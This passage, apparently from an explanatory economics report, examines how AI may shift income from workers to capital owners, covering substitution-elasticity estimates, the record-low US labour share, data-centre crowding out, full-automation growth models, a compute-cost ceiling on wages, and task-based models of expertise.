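| Before | – | – | 1.82 |
| Price of AI halves | +1.0% | +89% | 1.85 |
| Weight of AI doubles | −1.9% | +81% | 1.73 |
| Both | 0.0% | +245% | 1.78 |

Cheaper AI and a larger role for AI each nearly double the amount of AI capital, and σ is 0.89 in both cases. But graduates' pay rises relative to other workers' when AI gets cheaper and falls when AI takes a larger role. The fall in output in the second case is less believable, since companies would be unlikely to choose a way of working that made them produce less. Output falls because the model makes the economy depend on a scarce input. The effect on relative pay is more plausible, because a larger weight for AI means a smaller one for the people and equipment it works alongside.

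### How far to trust the 0.89

Luduvice and Pinheiro re-estimate the model on 500 resampled versions of their data and get a range of 0.76 to 0.95 for σ. The upper limit partly reflects their method, which breaks down when σ is very close to 1. They therefore exclude values between about 0.95 and 1.05, and 92 of the 500 runs ended at or near the edge of the allowed range. No run gave a σ above 1, but every search started below 1 and never tried values above it. A separate check that tried values on both sides found that those above 1 fit the data worse. The evidence therefore favours a σ below 1, but it could be so close to 1 that more AI would barely change income shares.

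The conditions specific to AI apply only from 2013, which leaves about eleven years of data. Starting them in 1995, 2000 or 2005 instead gives similar estimates, from 0.89 to 0.92. But for most of those years "AI capital" means ordinary computers, so the agreement suggests that computers have complemented graduates for a long time and is little evidence about AI models. The data end in 2024, before AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, came into wide use.

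The model's largest restriction is that AI can interact only with the graduates' bundle. A call-centre worker without a degree cannot lose work to a chatbot, and AI affects that worker only by making the graduates' bundle more plentiful. Luduvice and Pinheiro say that letting workers without degrees interact with AI would change their finding that AI hardly affects this group. Customer service and clerical work employ many people without degrees, so we cannot use the model to tell whether their wage income would fall before that of graduates.

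### AI patents and pay in Europe

Minniti and colleagues study the labour share directly, without estimating σ. Across 238 European regions from 2000 to 2017, they find that labour's share fell faster where inventors filed more AI patents. Each doubling of a region's AI patenting was associated with a labour share 0.5 to 1.6 per cent lower, or 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points at the average share of 52 per cent. After the 2008 financial crisis, a doubling was associated with a share about 2.1 per cent lower. Their estimate of the actual loss caused by AI is smaller, at 0.09 to 0.31 points.

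The loss came mostly through pay. AI patenting had no detectable effect on the employment share of workers with high or medium levels of education, so their part of income shrank because they earned less than they otherwise would have. Among workers with little education, a small rise in employment offset some of the fall in pay. In a follow-up study, Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2026) find that AI reduced the ratio of total wage costs for high-skilled workers to those for low-skilled workers by nearly 7 per cent on average, about half through pay and half through employment. Countries that specialise in AI account for most of the effect.

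This finding and the Cleveland study's, that cheaper AI helps graduates, can both be right if they describe different changes. A patent records something new that AI can do, which is closer to raising AI's weight than to lowering its price. When Luduvice and Pinheiro double the weight, graduates' relative pay also falls, by about 5 per cent.

Patents are an imperfect measure of AI use because they show where people invent AI, and companies may use it somewhere else. Minniti and colleagues control for factors including investment, research spending, productivity, industry mix and the concentration of firms, but regions that patent heavily may differ in ways that these controls miss. Their study period also ends before generative AI, so the inventions include many industrial systems unlike chatbots.

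### A record low in the US labour share

Workers in US non-farm businesses received 52.7 per cent of output in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). This was the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The previous low was 52.8 per cent in the second quarter, reported in the Bureau's *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Over the year to the third quarter, hourly pay and benefits rose by 0.7 per cent after inflation, while output per hour rose by 2.4 per cent.

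A second measure divides employees' pay and benefits by the income of the whole economy. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports this share for the same quarter, using Commerce Department figures. On current trends, 2026 will be the only year since 1929 in which employees received less than half of the economy's income.

AI cannot have started the decline in labour's share of income. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) dates the decline to the 1980s, and Autor and Kausik's data show a slow decline from 1954 to 2019. Luduvice and Pinheiro put the AI capital stock at $15 billion in 2018, in an economy producing more than $20 trillion a year, so the owners of that capital could not have been collecting a noticeable share of income. AI may have added to the decline since then, but the aggregate figures cannot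 separate its contribution from the existing trend.

### Data centres and the rest of investment

AI could also lower labour's income before it does any worker's job, because building it draws investment away from other uses. In *AI Versus Everything Else* (2026), the economist Paul Krugman claims that spending on data centres is crowding out other investment. When an economy is near full employment, a large new borrower pushes up interest rates, and other borrowers drop out. The argument fails when unemployment is high, because extra spending can then encourage other investment.

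In *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?* (2026), Krugman cites an estimate that a 200-megawatt campus for training AI models costs about $8.2 billion. The campus employs between 50 and 150 people once it is running. The average US worker works with about $700,000 of fixed assets, so the same money spent elsewhere would equip more than 10,000 workers, roughly a hundred times as many.

Those 10,000 people do not all end up unemployed. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, expects wages to grow more slowly, and possibly fall in real terms, because the whole workforce shares fewer factories, offices and warehouses. This resembles the case in Yango's simulation where investment in AI temporarily shrinks the stock of buildings and equipment. The effect depends on how much other investment AI displaces. If a third of income goes to the owners of buildings and equipment, a 1 per cent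 fall in buildings and equipment per worker lowers pay by about a third of a per cent. With about 160 million workers, Krugman's figure implies total assets of about $110 trillion, so data centres would have to displace about $1.1 trillion of other assets to lower pay by that much.

The comparison probably overstates the long-run loss. The national accounts include houses in fixed assets, but houses employ no one once they are built. Krugman names housing as one of the two sectors hit hardest, and a dollar that data centres take from home building eliminates fewer permanent jobs than a dollar taken from factories. Building data centres also temporarily counters the loss. According to Fortune (2026), data centres are behind the current strength of construction and manufacturing. The magazine adds that in the 1990s a few companies invested first and wage growth followed once cheaper software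 had spread, but it warns that AI may not repeat that timetable.

In *Technology, Capital and Skills* (2026), published in June, Krugman recalled that the economist David Ricardo came to believe in 1821 that machinery could hurt workers even while it raised output. Krugman was then becoming less pessimistic about AI doing the same. By October he was worried again, but about what AI costs to build rather than what it can do. This suggests that wage income would fall first for people in industries that borrow heavily, such as home building, rather than for office workers whose tasks AI can perform.

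### Can a past σ predict what AI will do?

The case for using past estimates is that σ has been stable and below 1 for sixty years, through a great deal of technical change. The studies that Knoblach and colleagues reviewed span the spread of computers and industrial robots, and Oberfield and Raval find that σ in manufacturing has, if anything, drifted down since 1970. Many of those technologies also took over work that people had done. Each time, some of the remaining work still needed people, which kept capital and labour complementary.

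The argument against relying on σ is that an estimate made with b held constant predicts only what happens when firms get more machines that do the same things as before, whereas automation mostly changes b. Even an economist who knew the exact σ for US manufacturing in 1970 would have predicted the wrong direction for labour's share.

σ may also change as AI spreads. *AI and Scale* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, derives it from the costs of automation. Training a model for a task is a fixed cost, and running it costs a little more each time, so automation pays first in firms that do the task very often. When computing gets cheaper, many tasks cross the point where AI costs less than a person, and firms substitute readily. Later, the tasks still left to people are those where AI has the least advantage. In a version of the model fitted to computer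 vision, in which software interprets images, σ between AI and labour starts above 1 and falls below it. Labour's share first falls and then recovers. The model projects that by 2035, firms employing 60 per cent of workers will have automated. An estimate from any one year would be wrong for the others, and one from the early years would be too gloomy.

Luduvice and Pinheiro's AI series provides a rough test. From 2018 to 2024, the AI stock grew about fortyfold while its price fell by 85 per cent, so its value rose about sixfold. The dollar value of US output rose by about 40 per cent. If the owners of AI earned a steady return on each dollar invested, AI's share of income grew more than fourfold. If σ were 0.89 and AI's weight had not changed, its share should have fallen by about a third.

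These numbers fit either a fixed weight on AI and a σ of about 1.7, which would make AI a gross substitute, or a σ of 0.89 and a rise in that weight of about sevenfold. The investment series behind them is rough and omits what large technology firms spend on their own data centres. A better series would change the 1.7 and sevenfold estimates but would not show which explanation is right, since each can account for any path of prices and quantities. If σ is 1.7, cheaper AI by itself will keep lowering labour's share. If the weight is rising, the loss depends on which new tasks AI takes on, and it will fall first on the people who do those tasks now.

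## Capital that can do all the work

Every machine behind the historical estimates of σ needed people at some stage of its manufacture or use. To study machines that would need no people, economists have built models with two kinds of capital, one that makes workers more valuable and one that can replace them. In some of these models pay falls towards zero. In others it falls for decades and then recovers, or ends up higher on average than before. The outcome depends largely on the cost of having a machine do an hour of human work.

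### Machines that join the workforce

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, built an early model of this kind in 2001. World output is

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ, with L = H + U

M is ordinary computers and K is all other ordinary capital. Labour, L, consists of H, which is people, and U, which is computers intelligent enough to do a person's job. Adding M or K raises pay, while added U competes with people one for one.

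At first computers are expensive, and owners buy them only for ordinary uses, where they earn more than they would by replacing people. As computers get cheaper, owners buy more of them and each additional one earns less. Eventually a computer can earn just as much by doing a person's job, and owners start buying machine intelligence too. From then on, wages equal what a computer earns and fall as fast as the price of computers.

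In Hanson's example, computer prices halve every two years. World output grows by 4.3 per cent a year before machine intelligence and by 45 per cent a year afterwards. Pay rises before machine intelligence and then halves every two years, as computer prices do. People who own a constant fraction of the capital still grow rich. Pay would keep rising if buyers insisted on some services that only people can provide and spent a constant fraction of their income on them.

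Hanson also models computers taking over jobs gradually, starting with those where people's advantage over computers is smallest. Suppose jobs are ranked by this advantage, and it is three times as large three-quarters of the way up the ranking as it is a quarter of the way up. If output per person grows by 22 per cent a year, the share of jobs done by computers rises from 25 to 75 per cent in four years. By Hanson's formulas, pay falls by about a quarter over those four years, while output per person more than doubles.

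The fall in pay depends on Hanson's assumption that doubling every input less than doubles output (the exponents add up to 0.77). This would happen if land or some other input left out of the model could not grow. Hanson made this assumption to keep growth from accelerating without limit.

### How long pay stays down

*Robots, Growth, and Inequality* (Berg, Buffie and Zanna, 2016) also treats robots, including AI software, as extra workers. People and robots use a second stock of capital, made up of buildings and conventional machinery, much as in Yango's model of AI. Investors decide how much of each kind of capital to build.

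If robots are almost perfect substitutes for people, wages fall permanently. Investors first buy robots instead of buildings, which leaves workers with less to work with. Later the robots make buildings more profitable, so investors put up more buildings, which makes more robots worth buying. Robots and buildings can then grow together with hardly any labour. A tiny improvement in robots is enough to start this process if it makes them competitive with workers. Caselli and Manning's proof that wages rise does not apply here, because it assumes a constant interest rate, whereas here the return on capital stays above its old level.

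If robots are close but imperfect substitutes for workers and become much more productive over a couple of decades, pay falls at first, for the same reason as before, and then recovers. The things that only people can do become more valuable as both stocks of capital grow, and after about 20 years this gain outweighs the loss. The recovery can take much longer under other assumptions. *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?* (Berg, Buffie and Zanna, 2018), which uses a fuller version of the model, concludes that it "can easily take generations", even though output per person eventually rises by 30 to 240 per cent.

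These averages combine workers who fare differently. When Berg and colleagues model robots that can replace half of the workforce and assist the other half, the replaceable half's real pay falls by 40 per cent over 50 years. Their share of national income drops from 35 to 11 per cent, which implies that total income nearly doubles. Nobody loses a job, because pay in the model falls until everyone has work. The model predicts whose wage income falls first only because Berg and colleagues decide in advance which half robots can replace. They call that half "unskilled", though they stress that it may include highly educated people.

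Susskind (2017), in *A Model of Technological Unemployment*, lets the boundary between people's work and machines' work move. Making any product takes two tasks. "Traditional" capital always does one, and either people or "advanced" capital does the other. Susskind ranks products by how hard the second task is for a machine. Advanced capital does it for the easier products, a fraction i of the total, and people do it for the rest. Total wages are then

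wages = ψ × (1 − i) × Y

where ψ is the fraction of spending that pays for the second kind of task. If ψ is 0.6, labour receives 54 per cent of income when people do nine-tenths of these tasks and 18 per cent when they do three-tenths. Output would have to triple in between to keep wage income from falling.

In this model, improving traditional capital leaves labour's share unchanged, but improving advanced capital pushes people into fewer tasks. Susskind assumes that advanced capital improves by the same percentage every year and that savers keep investing in it. Output then grows too slowly to make up for the lost tasks, so wages decline to zero. Traditional capital is in fixed supply, and its owners receive rising rents throughout.

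### The argument for a labour share of zero

In December 2025 Trammell and Patel applied similar reasoning to AI. They argue that labour has limited what capital can produce, which has kept down capital's share of income, and that once full automation removes this limit, almost all income will go to the owners of capital.

Evidence besides estimates of σ also supports the historical claim. Most inventions save labour rather than capital. If a country had a hundred workers and a thousand robots that could do the same jobs, making the robots 1 per cent more efficient would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1 per cent more efficient, so inventors would concentrate on the robots. Growth in the richest countries has also been fairly steady for centuries, whereas an economy that could expand by building machines alone would grow faster every time the machines improved. Trammell later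 pointed out in an interview with Patel that no product yet has a fully automated supply chain. In US computers and electronics, capital receives only about half of the income once suppliers are included.

Piketty and a few others estimate that capital was already a gross substitute for labour. If they are right, the historical claim is wrong, but capital's share would rise even without full automation.

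The claim about full automation is open to more doubt. Trammell and Patel mean by it that machines can make every good, or a close substitute for it, and that capital is abundant. Some goods may have no close substitute, because part of what people pay for is that a person made them. Trammell took up this problem in March 2026 in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), with an example in which each person's satisfaction is

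10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

K is the amount of machine-made goods per person, and L is the amount of human-made goods, such as concerts. No matter how many concerts there are, they can add at most a tenth as much satisfaction as machine-made goods can. The table holds L at 1 and shows how spending changes as K grows.

| Machine-made goods per person (K) | Share of spending on human-made goods |
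|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

Machine-made goods become so plentiful that one more is worth almost nothing, so people spend nearly all their money on concerts performed by people. A mild preference for human work could therefore raise labour's share of income even after machines had taken over everything else.

Trammell doubts this will happen, mainly because inventors keep finding new uses for capital. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would tire of horses, cheese and yurts and spend their growing incomes on singers, but people bought cars and smartphones instead. Similarly, Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over half of US soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth today as competitors brought out new drinks. Human-made goods also take time to enjoy, and people give up more by spending that time as the alternatives improve.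 Trammell expects people who prefer a driverless taxi would refuse a ride with a human driver even if it were free.

The soda comparison may be unfair to human work because it sets one unchanging drink against a whole market, whereas people can invent new services for one another. In the interview with Patel, the economist Alex Imas, of Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, argued that concerts are the wrong example and that a more typical case would be a doctor who delivers a diagnosis in person after machines have done everything else. Imas described an experiment in which people offered much more for a one-off art print by a person than for one by AI. When there were 500 copies, offers for the human-made print fell a long way, while offers for the AI print did not change. The extra value of human work may therefore shrink when there is a lot of it. Imas also said that economists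 lack the data to tell how much buyers would pay to keep a person involved in most services.

### Whether capital keeps growing

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that labour's share of income could fall a long way if machines could replace people everywhere, but argues that reaching zero requires much more. Savers add to the capital stock only if new capital earns enough to cover depreciation and reward them for waiting. Albrecht puts that reward at 3 to 5 per cent a year. Depreciation on leading AI hardware could be 30 per cent a year, mostly because newer chips make older ones obsolete. Capital would then have to earn about 33 per cent a year, however large the stock grew, for accumulation to continue for ever.

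Suppose that σ is 2 in the CES formula and that, as capital becomes more abundant, the output added by another dollar of it falls towards 25 cents a year but never below. If depreciation is 10 per cent a year and savers want a 3 per cent return, capital keeps accumulating and labour's share of income tends to zero. If depreciation is instead 30 per cent, accumulation stops when capital receives 76 per cent of income and labour 24 per cent.

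Faster obsolescence has an offsetting benefit, which weakens this objection. Old chips lose value because a dollar now buys a better one, so the progress that raises depreciation also raises what new investment can earn. Albrecht acknowledges that the outcome depends on which effect is larger. Even if labour kept 24 per cent of income, that would be less than half its present share.

When machines and people are perfect substitutes, pay depends on what the machine costs. If a machine that costs $30 an hour does exactly what a person does, an employer will still pay a person up to $30. Labour's share shrinks as the number of machines grows, but perfect substitution alone does not make labour worthless. Albrecht overstates its effect in describing it as a second way for labour's share to reach zero, in which labour becomes worthless.

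### Pay when compute can do everything

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can eventually do every kind of work if it uses enough compute, the processing capacity on which AI systems run. Restrepo is a Yale economist who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. In the model, the total amount of compute grows without limit, but some work may take a great deal of it. For example, Restrepo treats a therapist's human touch as something AI could make up for with extra compute, though perhaps an impractical amount.

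Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or delivering goods, is work the economy needs more of as it grows. If the amount stayed the same while the economy grew, its price would rise without limit. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, and the price of that work stays within bounds. Restrepo suggests the arts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples of supplementary work.

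AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work. If people alone did some of this work, its output could not keep up with the rest of the economy, and its price would rise until using compute was worthwhile. Some supplementary work may stay entirely with people, but their pay for it does not rise forever, because AI would take it over if it became expensive enough.

Before this point, compute and people each make the other more productive. Afterwards they simply add up. If all work is bottleneck work, output is

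Y = A × (Q + human compute)

The price of a unit of compute is what one more unit would add to output. If AI would need four units to do a person's work, that person earns the price of four units, however large the economy becomes. Labour's share of income is the compute AI would need to do everything people do, divided by total compute, so it tends to zero as total compute grows.

This could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 basic operations a second, and that the world's computers together could perform about 10^21. If 4 billion workers each contribute 10^16, their total is 4 × 10^25, or 40,000 times what the computers can do. Labour's share would fall to about 4 per cent only after computing power had grown a million-fold. It could happen much sooner if AI can do people's jobs with far less compute than a brain uses.

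### Can average pay still rise?

Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below what they were before AI. If a representative 1 per cent of workers moved to a place without AI and worked as people did before, they would produce 1 per cent of the old economy's output, all of which went to workers. A competitive market already maximises total output, so this move cannot increase it. The 1 per cent must therefore already earn at least as much as they would produce without AI. The proof covers only total wages, so individual workers can still lose a great deal.

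Restrepo acknowledges that the proof assumes compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If production also needs other scarce inputs, such as land, workers in the AI-free zone would have to compete with the AI economy for these and might produce less than before. Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy, and argues that total income from wages and land would rise in any case. But a worker who owns no land could be worse off.

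Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo, are much less certain that workers will gain. Restrepo's proof starts from an economy with no automation, and they doubt that moving from today's partial automation to full automation would necessarily help workers. In the past, wages have fallen when machines mainly took over workers' most expert tasks. They add that owners of AI systems might gain enough political power to pay workers less than the value of their output.

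Thompson and colleagues argue that unlimited growth requires less automation than Restrepo assumes. AI may never replace athletes, because spectators care that a person is competing, but output can still grow without limit if AI does enough other work and sport is not a bottleneck. They also warn that scarce materials, such as rare-earth minerals, or slower growth in compute could hold output back.

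### A ceiling on pay

Restrepo's result for the distant future also gives a test that works at any time. Suppose AI can do an hour of someone's work to the same standard with q chip-hours of compute, and a chip-hour costs p. An employer can then buy that work for p × q. No employer will pay a person more, so

hourly pay ≤ p × q

If a chip-hour costs $3 and AI takes four chip-hours to do an hour of human work, the wage ceiling for that work is $12 an hour, and someone who earns $40 an hour for it cannot keep earning that much. If AI takes 20 chip-hours, the ceiling is $60 an hour and does not affect a $40 wage.

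The next table extends this to four hypothetical kinds of work. The last column is pay divided by q, the price at which AI becomes as cheap as a person.

| Work | Hourly pay | Chip-hours needed (q) | Ceiling at $3 a chip-hour | Price at which the ceiling reaches current pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 | 4 | $12 | $10.00 |
| B | $18 | 5 | $15 | $3.60 |
| C | $100 | 40 | $120 | $2.50 |
| D | $40 | 20 | $60 | $2.00 |

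AI is a perfect substitute for people in all four rows, so σ is infinite in each, and we can't get the order in which wages fall from the label "substitute". The last column gives that order. As compute gets cheaper, the ceiling on pay falls to the current wage in A first, then in B, C and D. A and D pay the same but come first and last, and C, the best-paid work, comes third. If a chip-hour cost $2.25, the ceiling for C would be $90 and its pay would have to fall by a tenth, while the ceiling for D would be $45 and its pay would not change.

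The ceiling also explains why the earlier models give different results. Pay falls in Hanson's model because computers keep getting cheaper, which lowers p, and in Susskind's because machines keep getting better at each task, which lowers q. In Restrepo's, p and q both settle above zero, and so does pay.

Chip rents and the chip-hours a task needs can move in opposite directions. According to Patel, an H100, an Nvidia AI chip, costs more to rent than it did three years ago, because better models have made computing time more valuable. If rents doubled while better software cut the chip-hours needed to a quarter, the ceiling would still fall by half. Thompson and colleagues report that, from 2014 to 2023, better algorithms did as much for language models as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute, whereas better hardware contributed a factor of 45. These figures are for training models,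 and the compute needed to run them may not have fallen as fast. Thompson and colleagues also cite a study of computer vision, which estimates that employing people would remain cheaper for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

Other costs raise the ceiling. If someone earning $50 an hour has to spend six minutes checking each hour's worth of AI output, that adds $5, and the ceiling for A rises from $12 to $17. Physical work also requires paying for a machine to do the lifting or driving. If the ceiling were $12 and the legal minimum wage were $15, nobody would have a job doing A.

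These studies do not rank occupations by q, and q is infinite for work that AI cannot yet do at any price. Restrepo therefore considers two paths. If compute is the main limit, AI takes over the tasks of people with the same skill starting with those that need the least compute, and pay changes gradually. If AI's abilities are the main limit, the order depends on which abilities developers achieve first. Pay can then drop suddenly, and it always does when AI learns the last task that only people with a particular skill could do. Thompson and colleagues expect compute to limit the automation of some tasks and ability to limit that of others.

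The ceiling applies to a particular kind of work, and people can move to another. Someone who earned $40 an hour doing A and can earn $25 elsewhere loses $15 an hour by moving, instead of $28 by staying. In Restrepo's model, people with several abilities tend to end up in the work that would take AI the most compute. If too many of them move into the same supplementary work, their pay there falls below the ceiling, and they keep doing that work because they cost less than AI.

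## Tasks, jobs and workers

The wage ceiling set by compute applies to each kind of work separately, but most jobs include several kinds. AI may type up a client's receipts cheaply but be useless at getting the client to send them. Predicting whose wage income will fall therefore requires knowing which tasks machines take over and how many people can do the tasks that remain.

### Dividing tasks between people and machines

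In 1998 the economist Joseph Zeira published an early model that treats production as a set of tasks, and Acemoglu and Restrepo build on it in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). Making a shirt, for example, involves designing it, spinning the yarn, weaving the cloth, keeping the accounts and selling the result, and either people or machines can do each task. The paper ranks the tasks from N − 1 to N in increasing order of people's advantage over machines. Machines do every task up to a point I, and people do the rest. Automation raises I. Inventing new tasks that suit people raises N and retires the oldest tasks.

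Wage income is output times the labour share, and automation affects both. When a machine takes over a task, labour's share of income falls, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. The task also becomes cheaper, so output grows and labour in the other tasks becomes more valuable, which is the productivity effect. New tasks raise both output and the labour share.

Suppose an economy has ten tasks, and each receives a tenth of all spending. Sixty people do six of them and 40 machines do the other four, so labour's share of income is 60 per cent. A machine rents for what a person earns. Engineers then build a machine that can do one more task. The 60 people spread out over the remaining five, and labour's share drops to 50 per cent. Output has to rise by a fifth to keep wage income where it was, and whether it does depends on how productive the new machine is.

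| Output of a machine in the new task, relative to a person | Output, 40 machines | Wage income, 40 machines | Wage income once machines can multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | +5% | −12% | +15% |
| 8 times | +21% | +0.5% | +52% |
| 20 times | +32% | +10% | +82% |

The weakest machine reduces wage income the most, by an eighth. Firms adopt it because it halves the cost of the task, but that saving is too small to make up for the lost work. Economists call this "so-so" automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo expect it mainly where the displaced workers were low-paid and the machine is only slightly better than they were. An example would be an AI system that answered customers' calls a little more cheaply than low-paid call centre staff.

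In the last column, investors add machines until the rent returns to its old level. Wage income then rises in every row, as Caselli and Manning's result implies, although labour's share stays at 50 per cent. So-so automation therefore lowers wage income only while capital is scarce.

New tasks can restore the labour share. If a new task that only people can do replaces one of the five that machines now do, labour's share returns to 60 per cent. New kinds of work have appeared on a large scale. About 60 per cent of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialities that did not exist in 1940, according to *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026).

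Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that the balance has since shifted. They attribute the slow growth of US wage income in the three decades before their study to faster displacement, fewer new tasks and weak productivity growth. They infer the first two from changes in each industry's labour share that prices cannot explain. Growing market power could produce the same pattern, as it could in Autor and Kausik's work, though Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates are consistent with separate measures of automation.

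The model also offers a reason why Autor and Kausik found a σ below 1 while machines were taking over people's tasks. In the model, σ between capital and labour equals the elasticity of substitution between tasks, so it can be 0.6 even where a machine does a particular task exactly as a person would. For example, a loom may be a perfect substitute for a weaver even though cloth is a poor substitute for a design. The loom takes work from weavers but gives designers and salespeople more cloth to work with, so whether it is a substitute or a complement depends on the task.

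### Easy tasks and expert tasks

People in the ten-task economy are interchangeable, so they all gain or lose together. In practice, some tasks need years of training. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, add differences in expertise to the task model with two assumptions. Each worker in an occupation has to do all the tasks that machines have not taken over, and people with more expertise can do any task that people with less can do, but not the other way round.

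Their main example compares two kinds of US clerk whose routine work computers took over between 1980 and 2018. Pay is adjusted for inflation, and the last column is calculated assuming that average hours did not change.

| Occupation | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 | Wage income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 | −5% |
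| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 | +139% |

Accounting software took over basic bookkeeping, the easy part of accounting clerks' job, and left them the problem-solving. Scanners and stock systems took over inventory clerks' hardest work, such as tracking stock and calculating prices, and left them counting and shelving, which almost anyone can do. Pay therefore rose for accounting clerks and fell for inventory clerks, while employment fell among accounting clerks and rose among inventory clerks.

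In an invented example, preparing a small firm's tax return takes two hours, half an hour on each of four tasks: typing in receipts, chasing missing papers, filling in the form, and deciding which tax reliefs the client can claim. Only the last task needs training. In one town, 1,000 trained preparers earn $30 an hour, so a return costs $60. Several thousand office workers, who earn $20 an hour in other jobs, could do the first three tasks. If the price of a return halved, clients would buy four times as many. AI costs nothing to run in this example.

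Suppose AI takes over typing in receipts. A return now takes an hour and a half, and preparers spend a third of the day on reliefs instead of a quarter. Suppose also that 200 of the 1,000 preparers cannot keep up with the harder mix of work and leave. The other 800 produce 7 per cent more returns than the whole group did before, which lowers the price only slightly, and their pay rises to almost $39 an hour.

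Now suppose AI decides on reliefs instead. It saves the same half hour, but the office workers can now do the job, and they keep moving into it until its pay is no higher than in their old one.

| | Before | AI types in receipts | AI decides on reliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparers | 1,000 | 800 | 3,000 |
| Returns a day | 4,000 | 4,267 | 16,000 |
| Price of a return | $60 | $58 | $30 |
| Hourly pay | $30 | $38.70 | $20 |
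| Wage income a day | $240,000 | $248,000 | $480,000 |

When AI decides on tax reliefs, the occupation's total wage income doubles, but nobody in it is paid more than before. The 2,000 newcomers earn the same $20 an hour they earned elsewhere, and the 1,000 trained preparers have lost a third of their pay. Together, the 3,000 workers earn $80,000 a day less than they did. Figures for the occupation alone would show a boom. The gains have gone to clients, who pay half as much for a return.

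The 200 departures are an extra assumption. In Autor and Thompson's formal model, automating easy tasks leaves the number of people in an expert job unchanged, and the job shrinks only relative to jobs that have become easier. They argue less formally that a harder mix of tasks reduces the number of people who qualify. If no one left, all 1,000 preparers would earn about $35 an hour.

### How much expertise explains

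To test the idea, Autor and Thompson measured the expertise of every task in 303 US occupations, using the words in official job descriptions from 1977 and 2018. Tasks count as expert if they are described in rare words specific to one field rather than everyday words, so "makes beds" scores very low. The measure can underrate expert tasks described in plain language. For example, a physicist's task of devising tests for materials scored below average. Autor and Thompson then used a language model's numerical representation of each description to find which tasks had disappeared from each occupation and which were new.

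As predicted, pay rose faster and employment grew more slowly in occupations that became more expert. In estimates from lecture slides by Autor and Thompson, an increase in expertise of a tenth of a standard deviation is associated with pay growth about 1.6 per cent higher per decade and employment growth about 5 per cent lower. The occupation's total wage income therefore grows more slowly, even though its remaining workers are better paid. In the extreme case of proofreaders, hourly pay rose by 44 per cent from 1980 to 2018, compared with 20 per cent in other occupations, but 60 per cent of the jobs disappeared, so the occupation's total wage income fell by roughly 40 per cent.

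Occupations that lost more tasks than they gained tended to lose jobs, whichever tasks they were. Changes in expertise explain only about 4 per cent of the differences in pay growth between occupations within the same broad group, and 2 per cent of the differences in employment growth. The direction of the effect is well supported, but a forecast for any one occupation would often be wrong.

Average pay can also rise when no individual's pay does. If a firm has two clerks on $10 an hour and two on $16, and dismisses the two lower-paid clerks, average pay rises from $13 to $16. This may explain some of the accounting clerks' 39 per cent increase.

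### The same AI, different jobs

Since expertise is relative to a job, the same AI system can raise pay in one occupation and lower it in another. Autor and Thompson give the example of software. If AI writes routine code, a senior engineer is freed from a chore and can spend more time on design, while a junior engineer loses the most expert part of the job. They predict that pay will rise for senior engineers and fall for juniors, and that more people may enter the field. So far the increase in entry looks doubtful, because hiring of young workers in exposed occupations has weakened.

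An AI system that diagnosed well would take over one of doctors' most expert tasks and might lower their pay. Nurse practitioners, whom the rules often bar from diagnosing, could take on the work and earn more if regulators let them, but Autor and Thompson expect medical associations to resist.

The effect on workers also depends on the order in which machines take over tasks. At Amazon, stock systems first removed much of the thinking from warehouse work. The company is now automating the physical tasks, and Autor and Thompson expect the remaining jobs to become more technical, better paid and scarcer. In their formal model, machines instead start with the easier tasks and move on to harder ones. An occupation's pay keeps rising until machines take over its last expert task, then drops abruptly to the level of unskilled work. Years of rising pay are therefore weak evidence that an occupation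 is safe from automation.

### How strongly sales respond to price

In both versions of the tax example, clients bought many more returns when the price fell. If they had not, the town would have needed fewer preparers whichever task AI took over. In *AI and jobs*, Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) treat this response to price as one of the main influences on whether a technology creates or destroys jobs. Economists measure it with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent.

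Suppose AI halves the labour needed for each unit of a product, hourly pay does not change, and competition makes firms pass the whole saving on to customers. If labour is the only cost, the price halves. If labour is 40 per cent of the cost, the price falls by 20 per cent. The table shows the change in employment.

| Price elasticity of demand | Labour is the only cost | Labour is 40% of cost |
|---|---|---|
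| 0 | −50% | −50% |
| 0.5 | −29% | −44% |
| 1 | 0 | −37% |
| 2 | +100% | −22% |
| 3 | +300% | −2% |

The usual rule, that employment rises when the elasticity of demand is above 1, holds only in the middle column. When the price also covers other costs, the elasticity has to be above 3.1, because customers respond to the price of the whole product, and cheaper labour may hardly change it. The threshold would be higher if AI were expensive to run or if the firm kept some of the saving as profit.

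A firm needs only one set of accounts, so demand for bookkeeping may not respond much to its price. The 32 per cent fall in accounting clerks' jobs could therefore have happened because software let fewer people do a fixed amount of work. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that this explanation is plausible, but they rule it out in their model by assuming an elasticity above 1, to isolate the effect of expertise. The two explanations have different implications for AI. Training more people would have created more accounting jobs if expertise was the limit, but would only have lowered pay if demand was.

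### Workers who build AI and workers who compete with it

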